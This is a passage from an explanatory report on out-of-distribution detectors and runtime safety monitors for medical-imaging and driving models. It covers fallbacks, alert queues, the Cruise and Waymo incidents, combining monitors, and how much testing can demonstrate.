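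Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more widely in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, using three networks trained on Cityscapes and four collections of driving images. Their detector gave each pixel a Mahalanobis score for the class the network had predicted there. It greatly reduced classification errors, including on collections the networks had not trained on, but again left more of each image without a label. In Henriksson's earlier experiments, detectors improved as the underlying network became more accurate, but quickly got worse once the network started to memorise its training images.

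Henriksson's thesis does not analyse images as a sequence because he had no suitable public data. One of his example requirements limits how often performance may drop within ten successive images, but he could not test it because the labelled images were too far apart in time. These studies can therefore show how many pixels a detector rejects, but not how long a gap in the car's vision would last.

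### Two investigations of cars on sale

Production cars have had both kinds of error. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. It estimated that about 416,000 cars were involved. Drivers reported that their cars had slowed sharply without warning while a driver-assistance feature was on, sometimes repeatedly on a single trip. At that time, the agency knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

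The complaints concerned the car's driver-assistance system as a whole and did not identify an OOD detector as the source. They show that customers consider this kind of false alarm serious even when nobody is hurt. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because most drivers who experience it never write to a regulator, and complaints don't cover the hours in which cars brake correctly.

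In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with a feature sold as Full Self-Driving, which a driver must supervise. The agency had reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine, among other things, whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

A function that detects a dazzled or obscured camera is similar to an OOD detector, although it may look only for faults that its designers have listed, as the quality check in the Thai eye clinics did. Fog and glare are covariate shifts that affect the whole image for seconds or minutes, so a detector can combine evidence from many images before it raises an alarm, provided that the car is still far enough from the next hazard when it does. SMIRK's autoencoder seemed able to detect such conditions when it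 processed the whole image, but the developers then restricted its input to single objects, which excluded most of the scene. A car that must detect both fog and strange objects may need a separate detector for each, and the false alarms of both would then add up.

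## What happens after an alarm, and can people keep up?

An alarm makes a patient or road user safer only if what the system does next (the fallback) turns out better than acting on the model's answer would have. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify in advance how to respond to each monitor alert, from the immediate action to the repair of whatever caused it.

### What each fallback needs

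The main options differ in how long they take and in the harm they can do.

| Fallback | Time it needs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Minutes, if the patient is still there | A second trip, and no gain if the cause remains |
| Refer to a doctor | Minutes to weeks | Delayed treatment, or none if the patient never attends |
| Ask a remote operator | Seconds if one is free, much longer if not | The car blocks the road while it waits, or gets bad advice |
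| Hand control to the driver | Seconds, while the driver looks up and understands the scene | The driver reacts too late or wrongly |
| Slow down | Starts at once | A car behind may not slow in time |
| Stop in the lane | About 4 seconds from 108 km/h with hard braking, 15 with gentle braking | A collision from behind, or a blocked ambulance |
| Pull over | Longer than stopping, because the car has to find a space | The car moves while its view of the scene may be wrong |

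A car needs little information to stop in its lane, but to pull over and leave the road clear, its software must know what is beside, behind and underneath the car. An alarm means that the software may have misread the scene, and pulling over relies on that software more than stopping in the lane does.

A remote operator can give a second opinion, within limits. Senator Markey's office investigated seven driverless vehicle companies in the United States and found that the delay between cars and remote staff varied by company. Each company apparently decides how much delay is safe. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office points to a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on this. Remote staff also can't usually drive the car. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*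 (2026), some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training.

### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California's Public Utilities Commission. A law firm wrote the report, which deals mainly with what the company told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two accounts into one timeline.

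| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, where immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
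| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the taxi is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The first fallback was reasonable but late. The software had largely stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. Designers would want a car to respond the same way to any object it cannot identify.

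The second fallback caused further injury. Engineers call its goal a "minimal risk condition", but the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not the lowest possible risk. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Clearing the lane might have been sensible after a side impact, but the safe action with a person under the car was to stay still.

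The remote staff responded quickly by most standards, but the taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for them to prevent it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because its software had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared. The taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip.

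No OOD detector played a part in the crash, and Exponent found no fault, narrowly defined, in the hardware or software. The case matters here because a fallback needs separate evidence that it is safe in the situation at hand. Koopman's remedy also requires someone to be free to answer whenever a car stops.

### When alarms arrive faster than reviews

The people who handle alarms form a queue, like the clerks at a post office. Suppose one doctor reviews the clinic's flagged scans, takes 10 minutes over each on average, and works eight hours a day. That allows 48 reviews a day. If alarms come at random times and the length of a review also varies at random (following an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review begins is

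$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \text{average review time},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of alarms a day divided by the number the doctor can review.

| Alarms a day | Capacity used | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52% | 11 minutes |
| 40 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 45 | 94% | 2.5 hours |
| 47 | 98% | Nearly 8 hours |
| 100 | 208% | No stable average: it keeps growing |

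The wait for the doctor rises steeply well before alarms fill the doctor's whole day. Going from 40 alarms a day to 45 triples the wait, because a busy doctor has little spare time to catch up after a morning with unusually many alarms.

The last row shows the new scanner described earlier, which raised the clinic's alarms from about 25 a day to about 100. At that rate, the backlog grows by 52 scans a day. After a five-day week, 260 scans are waiting, and a patient whose scan triggers an alarm on Friday evening will wait more than five working days for a review. One doctor can't fix this by working harder, so the clinic has to add reviewers, shorten the reviews, raise fewer alarms or stop using the model on the new scanner.

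The formula also assumes that alarms are independent, which they often aren't. A software update, a heavy snowfall or a new staining method affects many inputs at once. Managers who set staffing by the average number of alarms will then have too few people on the days when the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. According to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 of Waymo's driverless taxis entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stoppages in the road, so some cars stopped more than once. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

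Besides the traffic jams, someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

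Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage caused a spike in requests to remote staff, and that the resulting backlog delayed some responses. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

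The published figures allow a rough test of the queue explanation. Waymo (2026) reports having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stoppages in December, spread evenly over 11 hours, come to about 13 a minute. If 70 agents were also working then and all of them served San Francisco, each could have spent more than five minutes on a request without falling behind, even if every crossing and stoppage had led to one. On these assumptions, the average load doesn't explain the backlog.

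A sudden surge of requests could have caused long stoppages, but only if each request took minutes or far fewer than 70 agents were free to answer. A waiting car sends no further requests, so this queue, unlike the clinic's, can't grow beyond the number of cars. If all 800 cars had asked at the same moment and 70 agents had taken 30 seconds per request, the last car would have had its answer within six minutes. For that car to wait 40 minutes, each request would have had to take three and a half minutes. If only 10 agents had been free for San Francisco, the last car would have waited 40 minutes even at 30 seconds per request.

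The stoppages may also have lasted longer because the power cut disabled cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and remote staff can't help a car they can't reach. Blocked cars may have added to the delay. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so even after an operator answered a trapped car's request, another car may have had to move first. Waymo has confirmed that the backlog contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how many of the 1,593 stoppages it caused.

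Waymo's main technical remedy was to have its cars request confirmation from remote staff less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Now the company can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, and the cars then need not contact remote staff at dark traffic signals. This is equivalent to raising the alarm threshold for one foreseeable situation. It prevents the surge in requests, but it also removes the human check at any junction where the car's plan is wrong. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote staff had corrected the cars at dark signals rather than simply agreed with them.

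### Alert burden in hospitals

Staff who see mostly false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. A queueing model in which every alarm gets the same attention leaves out this effect.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, shows how heavy the burden of alerts can get. It predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff; it is not an OOD detector. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, summarises a validation at a large academic hospital that had not helped to develop the model. The model had an AUROC of 63%, and it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Random alerts on 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the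 model caught less than twice as many as chance would.

If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, 180 of the 1,000 would trigger an alert, and about 23 of those 180 would have sepsis. If staff spent 10 minutes on each alerted patient, they would need 30 hours to find those 23, some of whom they would have recognised anyway.

Results for this first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUROCs of 82% to 92%. Even so, only a small share of alerts were correct and the alert burden remained high, as expected when most patients don't have sepsis. The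 study recommends ways of silencing some alerts, which reduces the workload but leads to a missed detection when the silenced alert is about a patient who does have sepsis.

These studies measured how many alerts staff received, not how many they ignored. Fatigue matters when choosing a threshold because a detector helps only if people act on its alarms. In the clinic example, the usual threshold caught 64 of the 100 unfamiliar scans. The cautious one caught 95 but raised about seven times as many false alarms. If doctors take every alarm seriously at the usual threshold but fewer than two-thirds of them at the cautious one, the cautious threshold protects fewer patients. Abdelqader's group advise hospitals to track how often staff override alerts and how long they take to act, which would show whether doctors are taking alarms less seriously.

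### Does the lack of an alarm make people less careful?

The opposite problem is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong answer when their own judgement would have been right. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions influenced radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced. A detector that raises no alarm might make a wrong suggestion even more persuasive.

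Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *PolypSAM-Open* that a warning flag would help doctors rely on colonoscopy software only when they should. Their software outlines polyps, small growths in the bowel, on the video image. When a surgical tool such as a wire snare comes into view, an ordinary model may outline it neatly as a polyp without warning the doctor. The researchers trained a detector on polyps and artificial noise, then tested it on 590 images of instruments that it had never seen. Its AUROC was 95.4%, compared with 42.6% for the ordinary model. No doctors took part in the test, so the effect on their behaviour remains a hypothesis.

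Suppose the clinic's doctors look at every scan together with the model's answer and catch 60% of its 595 errors, so 238 reach patients. The clinic then adds a perfect OOD detector, and doctors correct all 100 of the errors it flags. If they still catch 60% of the other 495, only 198 errors reach patients. But if the lack of an alarm makes doctors less careful and they catch fewer than about 52% of those 495, more errors reach patients than before the clinic added the detector.

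The imperfect error monitor from the earlier comparison has a much larger margin. At a 5% false alarm rate, it leaves 215 errors unflagged. If doctors corrected every flagged error but stopped checking the unflagged scans, those 215 errors would reach patients, which is still fewer than the original 238.

People can reasonably trust a diagnosis slightly more when an OOD detector raises no alarm, but even the perfect detector lowers the error rate by only about one percentage point on the scans it accepts. Hospitals should therefore tell staff what the detector checks for and avoid displaying a green tick, which would suggest that someone had verified the diagnosis. To test whether the absence of an alarm misleads doctors, researchers could show two groups of them the same wrong diagnoses and tell only one group that a detector had found nothing unusual.

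### Starting with full review

Expert time is scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to use it to improve the detector. The method from Vishwakarma and colleagues starts by sending every input to an expert. It lets the model handle inputs without an expert only when there is enough evidence that the rate of missed detections will stay below a chosen limit $\alpha$, such as 5%.

As in the clinic example, a low score means an unfamiliar input. The expert reviews every input that scores at or below the current threshold. The expert also checks a random share $p$ of the inputs above it, because otherwise nobody would learn what the detector was missing. For any candidate threshold $\lambda$, the system estimates the missed-detection rate from the $N$ unfamiliar inputs so far:

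$$\hat{m}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i > \lambda].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_i > \lambda]$ is 1 if input $i$ would have passed and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the system flagged the input at the time, $1/p$ if the input passed but a random check found it, and 0 if it passed unchecked. With $p = 0.2$, each unfamiliar input that a random check finds counts as five, because four others probably passed unchecked. The system can't count the unfamiliar inputs that nobody checked, so it divides by the number that experts have identified. This makes the estimate somewhat too high, which is safer than too low.

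An estimate from a few cases could be low by luck, so the system adds a safety margin $\psi$ and picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\hat{m}(\lambda) + \psi \leq \alpha.$$

The margin that the researchers prove to be sufficient is

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\frac{3cN}{2} + \ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c = 1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of candidate thresholds, $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and $\beta$ is the share of the unfamiliar inputs that came from random checks. The margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. It holds simultaneously for all thresholds and all later times, so the data can be analyzed after every input without weakening the guarantee. Checking fewer of the accepted inputs saves work but widens the margin through the term $\beta/p^2$.

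The proof assumes that inputs are independent, that the mix of unfamiliar inputs doesn't change, and that the expert is always right. The guarantee still holds if the base rate or the familiar inputs change, since neither affects the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass.

The main drawback is the long wait before the system can loosen its threshold. In simulations with a 5% limit, this took about 14,000 inputs when 2.5% of them were unfamiliar, and 1,770 when 20% were. Both figures correspond to roughly 354 unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of scans were unfamiliar, collecting that many would take about 35,400 scans, or 71 days in a clinic that processes 500 a day. The simulations also used a narrower margin than the proven one, with constants chosen by trial on simulated coin tosses. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the same accepted failure probability of 20%, the proven margin would require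 roughly 17,000 unfamiliar scans, which would take the clinic more than nine years to collect.

In this first phase, a hospital where doctors already read every scan loses only the time that the model would have saved. The later phase may be more disappointing. With the clinic's overlapping scores, a threshold that misses 5% of unfamiliar scans flags 37% of all scans. Random checks at $p = 0.2$ add a fifth of the rest, so doctors still review about 49%, or 247 scans a day. Five doctors could not quite keep up, since at 48 reviews each they would finish 240.

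When the unfamiliar inputs change, evidence from earlier cases becomes misleading. Vishwakarma's group tested a version that uses only the most recent unfamiliar cases and detects a change when $\hat{m}(\lambda) - \psi$ exceeds $\alpha$. Using fewer cases detects changes sooner but keeps the margin $\psi$ wide. After a change is detected, the most cautious variant returns to having people review every case. The clinic would then have to handle 500 reviews a day at short notice, so it needs reserve staff or has to slow down its examinations.

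### Reviewing one case in twenty

In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) cap the physicians' workload instead of fixing the error rate. Physicians review at most 5% of cases, and the system uses their answers to correct later scores without retraining the model.

CHILD keeps a record of past scores and finds the boundary that best splits them into a low group and a high group. It asks for a review when a new score falls just above that boundary, where an unfamiliar case could pass as familiar. It then stores the features of the reviewed cases in two collections, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For each new case with original score $s$, it calculates

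$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \kappa\,\big[(S_{\text{fam}} - S_{\text{unf}}) + H\big],$$

where $S_{\text{fam}}$ and $S_{\text{unf}}$ are the case's similarities to the closest stored example of each kind, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The term $H$ is zero unless one of the similarities is at least 0.8. It then adds or subtracts 1, depending on which kind is closer. A case that closely resembles a confirmed unfamiliar one thus becomes much more likely to trigger an alarm.

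The researchers tested this by adding CHILD to an existing detector and running it on four medical image collections. The table shows FPR95, the missed-detection rate at the usual threshold.

| Images | Without reviews (%) | With 5% reviewed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC-4) | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| Skin conditions (Skin-40) | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) | 51.3 | 22.4 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 78.1 | 77.2 |
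| Average | 72.6 | 60.3 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from two of the four collections, and on average the detector still missed most unfamiliar images. No physicians took part. Reviews were simulated with the benchmark's labels, so every answer was correct and immediate. Real reviewers would make mistakes and might not answer until another hundred scans had come in.

CHILD's method of selecting cases could also fail when unfamiliar cases are rare. In the clinic example, where 1% of scans are unfamiliar, the best split of the scores into two groups is near 2, in the middle of the familiar scans' scores. Only about 2 of the 100 unfamiliar scans score above this split, so doctors would use almost the whole budget confirming familiar ones. The Skin-40 test treats 40 conditions as known and 158 as unknown, so it probably contains a far higher share of unfamiliar images than a clinic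 would see.

The selection method made little difference. When the researchers chose the reviewed cases at random and kept the rest of the method, the average FPR95 was 62.5%, only about 2 points worse. A hospital can also use random reviews to estimate how many unfamiliar scans its detector misses. This would still be slow, because with 500 scans a day, a 5% review budget and a base rate of 1%, random reviews would find one unfamiliar scan every four days.

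## What other safeguards are needed, and how can the whole be shown to be safe?

Doctors and remote operators can correct only the cases that reach them. In the clinic example, an error monitor combined with a perfect OOD detector still left about 179 of the model's 595 errors unflagged. Protecting patients from those errors requires safeguards that don't depend on an input looking strange, and developers then have to show that the safeguards work together.

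### Matching safeguards to failures

| Failure that an OOD detector leaves open | Safeguard | Main limit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a known object in fog or a known disease on a new scanner | Training on such images, or filtering out the noise | It helps mostly with conditions the developers thought of |
| The model is wrong about an ordinary input | A monitor for the model's own errors | It misses confident errors |
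| A camera or other sensor is faulty | Fault checks and a second sensor | Bad weather can affect both sensors |
| A known object looks unusual, such as an overturned truck | Recognising features that stay the same in any setting | The methods were not designed for monitoring |
| Someone has altered the scene to fool the model | Training and design that harden the model against attack | Attackers can look for new methods |
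| The output is physically implausible, such as a car that appears from nowhere | Rules about how objects can move | Plausible errors pass |
| The system is running in conditions it was not designed for | Limits on place, weather and use | Someone has to write the limits and measure the conditions |
| Inputs change over weeks or months | Drift monitoring | It doesn't show whether the model has got worse |
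| The model works at one hospital but not at the next | Validation at each site | It needs local cases with confirmed diagnoses |

A safeguard against one failure may do nothing about another. Ferreira and colleagues note that a noise filter or backup sensor can help with a degraded image but not with an overturned truck, which would still look unfamiliar in a clearer image. For a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and is now used on people in winter coats, they suggest looking for faces instead of whole bodies. If an object, such as a dog, belongs to none of the model's classes, they advise against any fallback that relies on getting a better answer from the model, because the model would have no label for the object even with a second image.

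Some safety checks work without recognising what an obstacle is. In an example from Ferreira's group, an industrial robot uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares that with its own braking distance. A car can't rely on such a simple rule because it would stop for everything the laser detected. It has to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, so it again needs a learned model to tell the two apart.

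Limits on where a car may drive are often easier to enforce without the camera. Cheng and colleagues point out that if a car may drive only in Munich, an ordinary OOD detector is unlikely to notice that an image comes from another German city. Satellite positioning would show whether the car is in Munich.

Location data can also help when a monitor has withheld the model's answer. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, give the example of a car that is unsure about a road sign and looks up GPS data or alerts the driver. A map or radar can supply the missing information, which a monitor that only withholds answers can't do. This matters most in systems that can't just stop, such as aircraft.

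### What a second monitor adds

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous inputs and their misses are independent, both miss the same input only 1% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the second monitor adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. Between these extremes, with a miss rate $m$ for each monitor and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

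| Correlation between misses | Dangerous inputs that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two safeguards' misses nearly doubles the rate at which both miss. An engineer who multiplies the two miss rates without checking for correlation can therefore badly misjudge how safe the pair is.

False alarms add up when either monitor can raise the alarm. Two monitors that each have a 5% false alarm rate have a combined rate of 9.75% if their false alarms are independent and 10% if they never coincide. The clinic would then have about 965 or 990 false alarms per 10,000 scans, instead of 495 with one monitor. Requiring both monitors to agree would cut independent false alarms to about 25, but the pair would then miss 19% of dangerous inputs instead of 1%.

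A fair comparison between one detector and two holds the overall false-alarm rate constant. In the clinic example, a single detector with a 5% false-alarm rate missed 36% of unfamiliar scans. If two independent detectors of the same quality are used instead, each can have a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% for the same overall rate of 5%. Each then misses 48% of unfamiliar scans, but only 23% are missed by both. Adding the two scores and applying one threshold to the total reduces the misses to 12%, because two mildly suspicious scores can together trigger an alarm that neither would trigger alone.

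### Monitors that share the model's features

These gains depend on the monitors failing on different inputs, which is unlikely if both use numbers that the model computes. In the earlier experiment where a network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, a second score based on those features would have added little.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compared two monitors for a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right 79% of the time on ordinary test images. One monitor used the classifier's own features. The other was more independent and took its features from a separate autoencoder (the type of network in SMIRK's detector) trained on the same photographs. Both used the same outlier-detection method, and the researchers set both to reject 30% of the training images. They then altered the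 lighting of the test photographs.

| Source of the monitor's features | Classifier errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 23% | 23% |
| Separate autoencoder | 57% | 45% |

The paper reports these results as shares of all images, which makes it hard to see how weak the first monitor was. It rejected correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. The autoencoder did better than chance, but it rejected nearly half of the correct answers.

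The monitors were deliberately simple, and scores from a model's own outputs can detect ordinary errors well, as the softmax results showed. The autoencoder was also only partly independent because it was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so both networks could fail on a condition missing from those photographs. Similarly, a dirty camera lens on a car would affect both the model and any monitor that uses the same camera.

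### Measuring the effect on the whole system

The same paper proposes three measures for judging a monitor by what happens to the system instead of by its alarms. They use two scores for the events that follow an input. The safety return $R^S$ is high if nothing dangerous happens, and the mission return $R^M$ is high if the system gets its job done. Averaged over all inputs,

$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{\text{monitored}} - R^S_{\text{model alone}}\big],$$

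$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{\text{perfect model}} - R^S_{\text{monitored}}\big],$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_{\text{model alone}} - R^M_{\text{monitored}}\big].$$

The first two add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

In the simplest version, each unflagged error counts as one unit of hazard and each withheld correct answer as one unit of lost service. At 5% false alarms, the clinic's error monitor caught 380 of 595 errors and withheld 470 correct answers. Per scan, its safety gain is 0.038, its residual hazard 0.0215 and its availability cost 0.047. Zoppi and colleagues use the same counts under other names and add two ratios, the share of errors caught (64% here) and the share of withheld answers that are wrong (45%).

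The measures become more informative when errors differ in severity. Suppose that 95 of the 595 errors are missed cancers, each with a hazard of 1, and the other 500 lead to an unnecessary second look, each with a hazard of 0.05. The total hazard is 120. If the monitor catches 350 of the minor errors but only 30 of the missed cancers, it still catches 64% of the errors but removes only 40% of the hazard.

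Guerin's group used a driving simulator to show how far the two kinds of evaluation can diverge. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an object detector had to detect them in time. The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or a box appeared suddenly in front of the car. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

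The monitor did well on individual images, catching about three-quarters of those on which the detector was wrong and raising false alarms on only 6.5% of all images. It was much less effective at preventing accidents, stopping only half of the roughly 8 collisions that would have occurred in the 53 runs without it. The car's driving time also fell by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the run.

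Eight accidents are too few for a precise estimate. The simulated car also stopped instantly and had no traffic behind it, so the test left out the harm that braking can do. A better fallback, such as slowing down until the picture clears, might have kept more driving time with the same alarms.

In another of their tests, false alarms directly reduced safety. A drone that has lost its position must choose a landing place from a camera image, and the monitor rejects any candidate where it finds a road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. The monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe candidates, but it reduced the hazard at the final landing places by only about a third, because rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones.

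Researchers have since applied the three measures to other monitors, including a driving monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). They have also used the measures to test several kinds of monitor together.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors around a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Each monitor checked something different:

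- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, for example, and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
- The image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are). It rejected pictures with extreme values.
- The feature monitor applied the Outside-the-Box method to the network's detections, with ranges taken from correctly detected runways only.

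The researchers trained the network on synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least 70%. The network was wrong on 202 of every 1,000 pictures. The table gives the results per 1,000 pictures. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how many errors the researchers would have caught by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

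| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct answers lost | Errors caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Feature | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, because together they caught nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate results. They caught 48% of the errors, close to the figure of about 51% expected if monitors with these individual rates failed independently. But monitors that rejected pictures at random would also fail independently. The domain and image monitors did hardly better than chance here, so their complementary results are weak evidence that they detect different dangers.

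The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without the monitors. The table's count of correct answers lost to the domain monitor needs to be read differently, because it includes some pictures taken outside the permitted approach, where the designers never intended the system to work.

In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the test pictures. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. The feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct answers, which is worse than chance. It examines the boxes the network draws, so it probably had nothing to examine when the network missed the runway entirely.

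In the thickest fog, the network was still right about 71% of the pictures, but the image monitor rejected 94% of those correct answers. Dario's group consider such losses acceptable because these conditions are rare. A better defence is that they had specified the system only for clear daylight. The domain monitor could not enforce that limit because its data did not include weather, so the image monitor enforced it instead.

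The researchers conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for a safety-critical system. However, they used simple monitors to illustrate a framework, and better ones could produce a different result.

### How much can testing prove?

If a detector has a true miss rate $m$, it catches all of $n$ independent unfamiliar inputs with probability $(1-m)^n$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which this probability is below 5%. After $n$ trials without a miss, the highest rate that remains possible is

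$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The clinic in the worked example receives about five unfamiliar scans a day, so it would need a long time to collect enough of them.

| Claim about the miss rate | Trials needed, with no misses | Time for the clinic to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10 | 29 | 6 days |
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 60 days |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.6 years |
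| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16 years |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 4,700. Experts would also have to identify the unfamiliar scans among all the others, or nobody would notice a miss.

The four claims in the table match the failure limits that Goldman and Tsotsos cite from the International Electrotechnical Commission for safety parts that act only occasionally. The lowest of the four levels allows one failure in 10 uses, and the highest allows one in 10,000. If each unfamiliar input counts as one use of the detector, the vision-language method that missed 24% of unfamiliar images on average would not meet even the lowest level.

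For road vehicles, demonstrating the target of at most $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour in this way would require 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would need more than 11 years, and after any important software update it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

Testing safety layers separately doesn't show how often they fail together. Suppose two monitors each complete 299 trials without a miss, which supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10,000, but this is a valid limit on how often both miss only if their misses are independent. To confirm that combined rate, testers would need about 30,000 trials with both monitors running. Engineers can use the design to argue that the misses are independent, for instance because one monitor uses radar and the other a camera,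 but the separate tests provide no evidence of this.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand successive camera images of the same deer are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Pictures of one runway are so similar that Dario's group kept them all in the same part of their data. For a claim about new runways, their sample size is closer to 79, the number of runways, than to 2,212, the number of pictures. Even with no failures on 79 runways, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7%.

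Above all, the calculation covers only the kinds of input that the testers sampled. If a clinic tested the detector only on scans that look nothing like the training data, its estimate would be precise but useless for near-OOD scans, which differ only subtly from that data.

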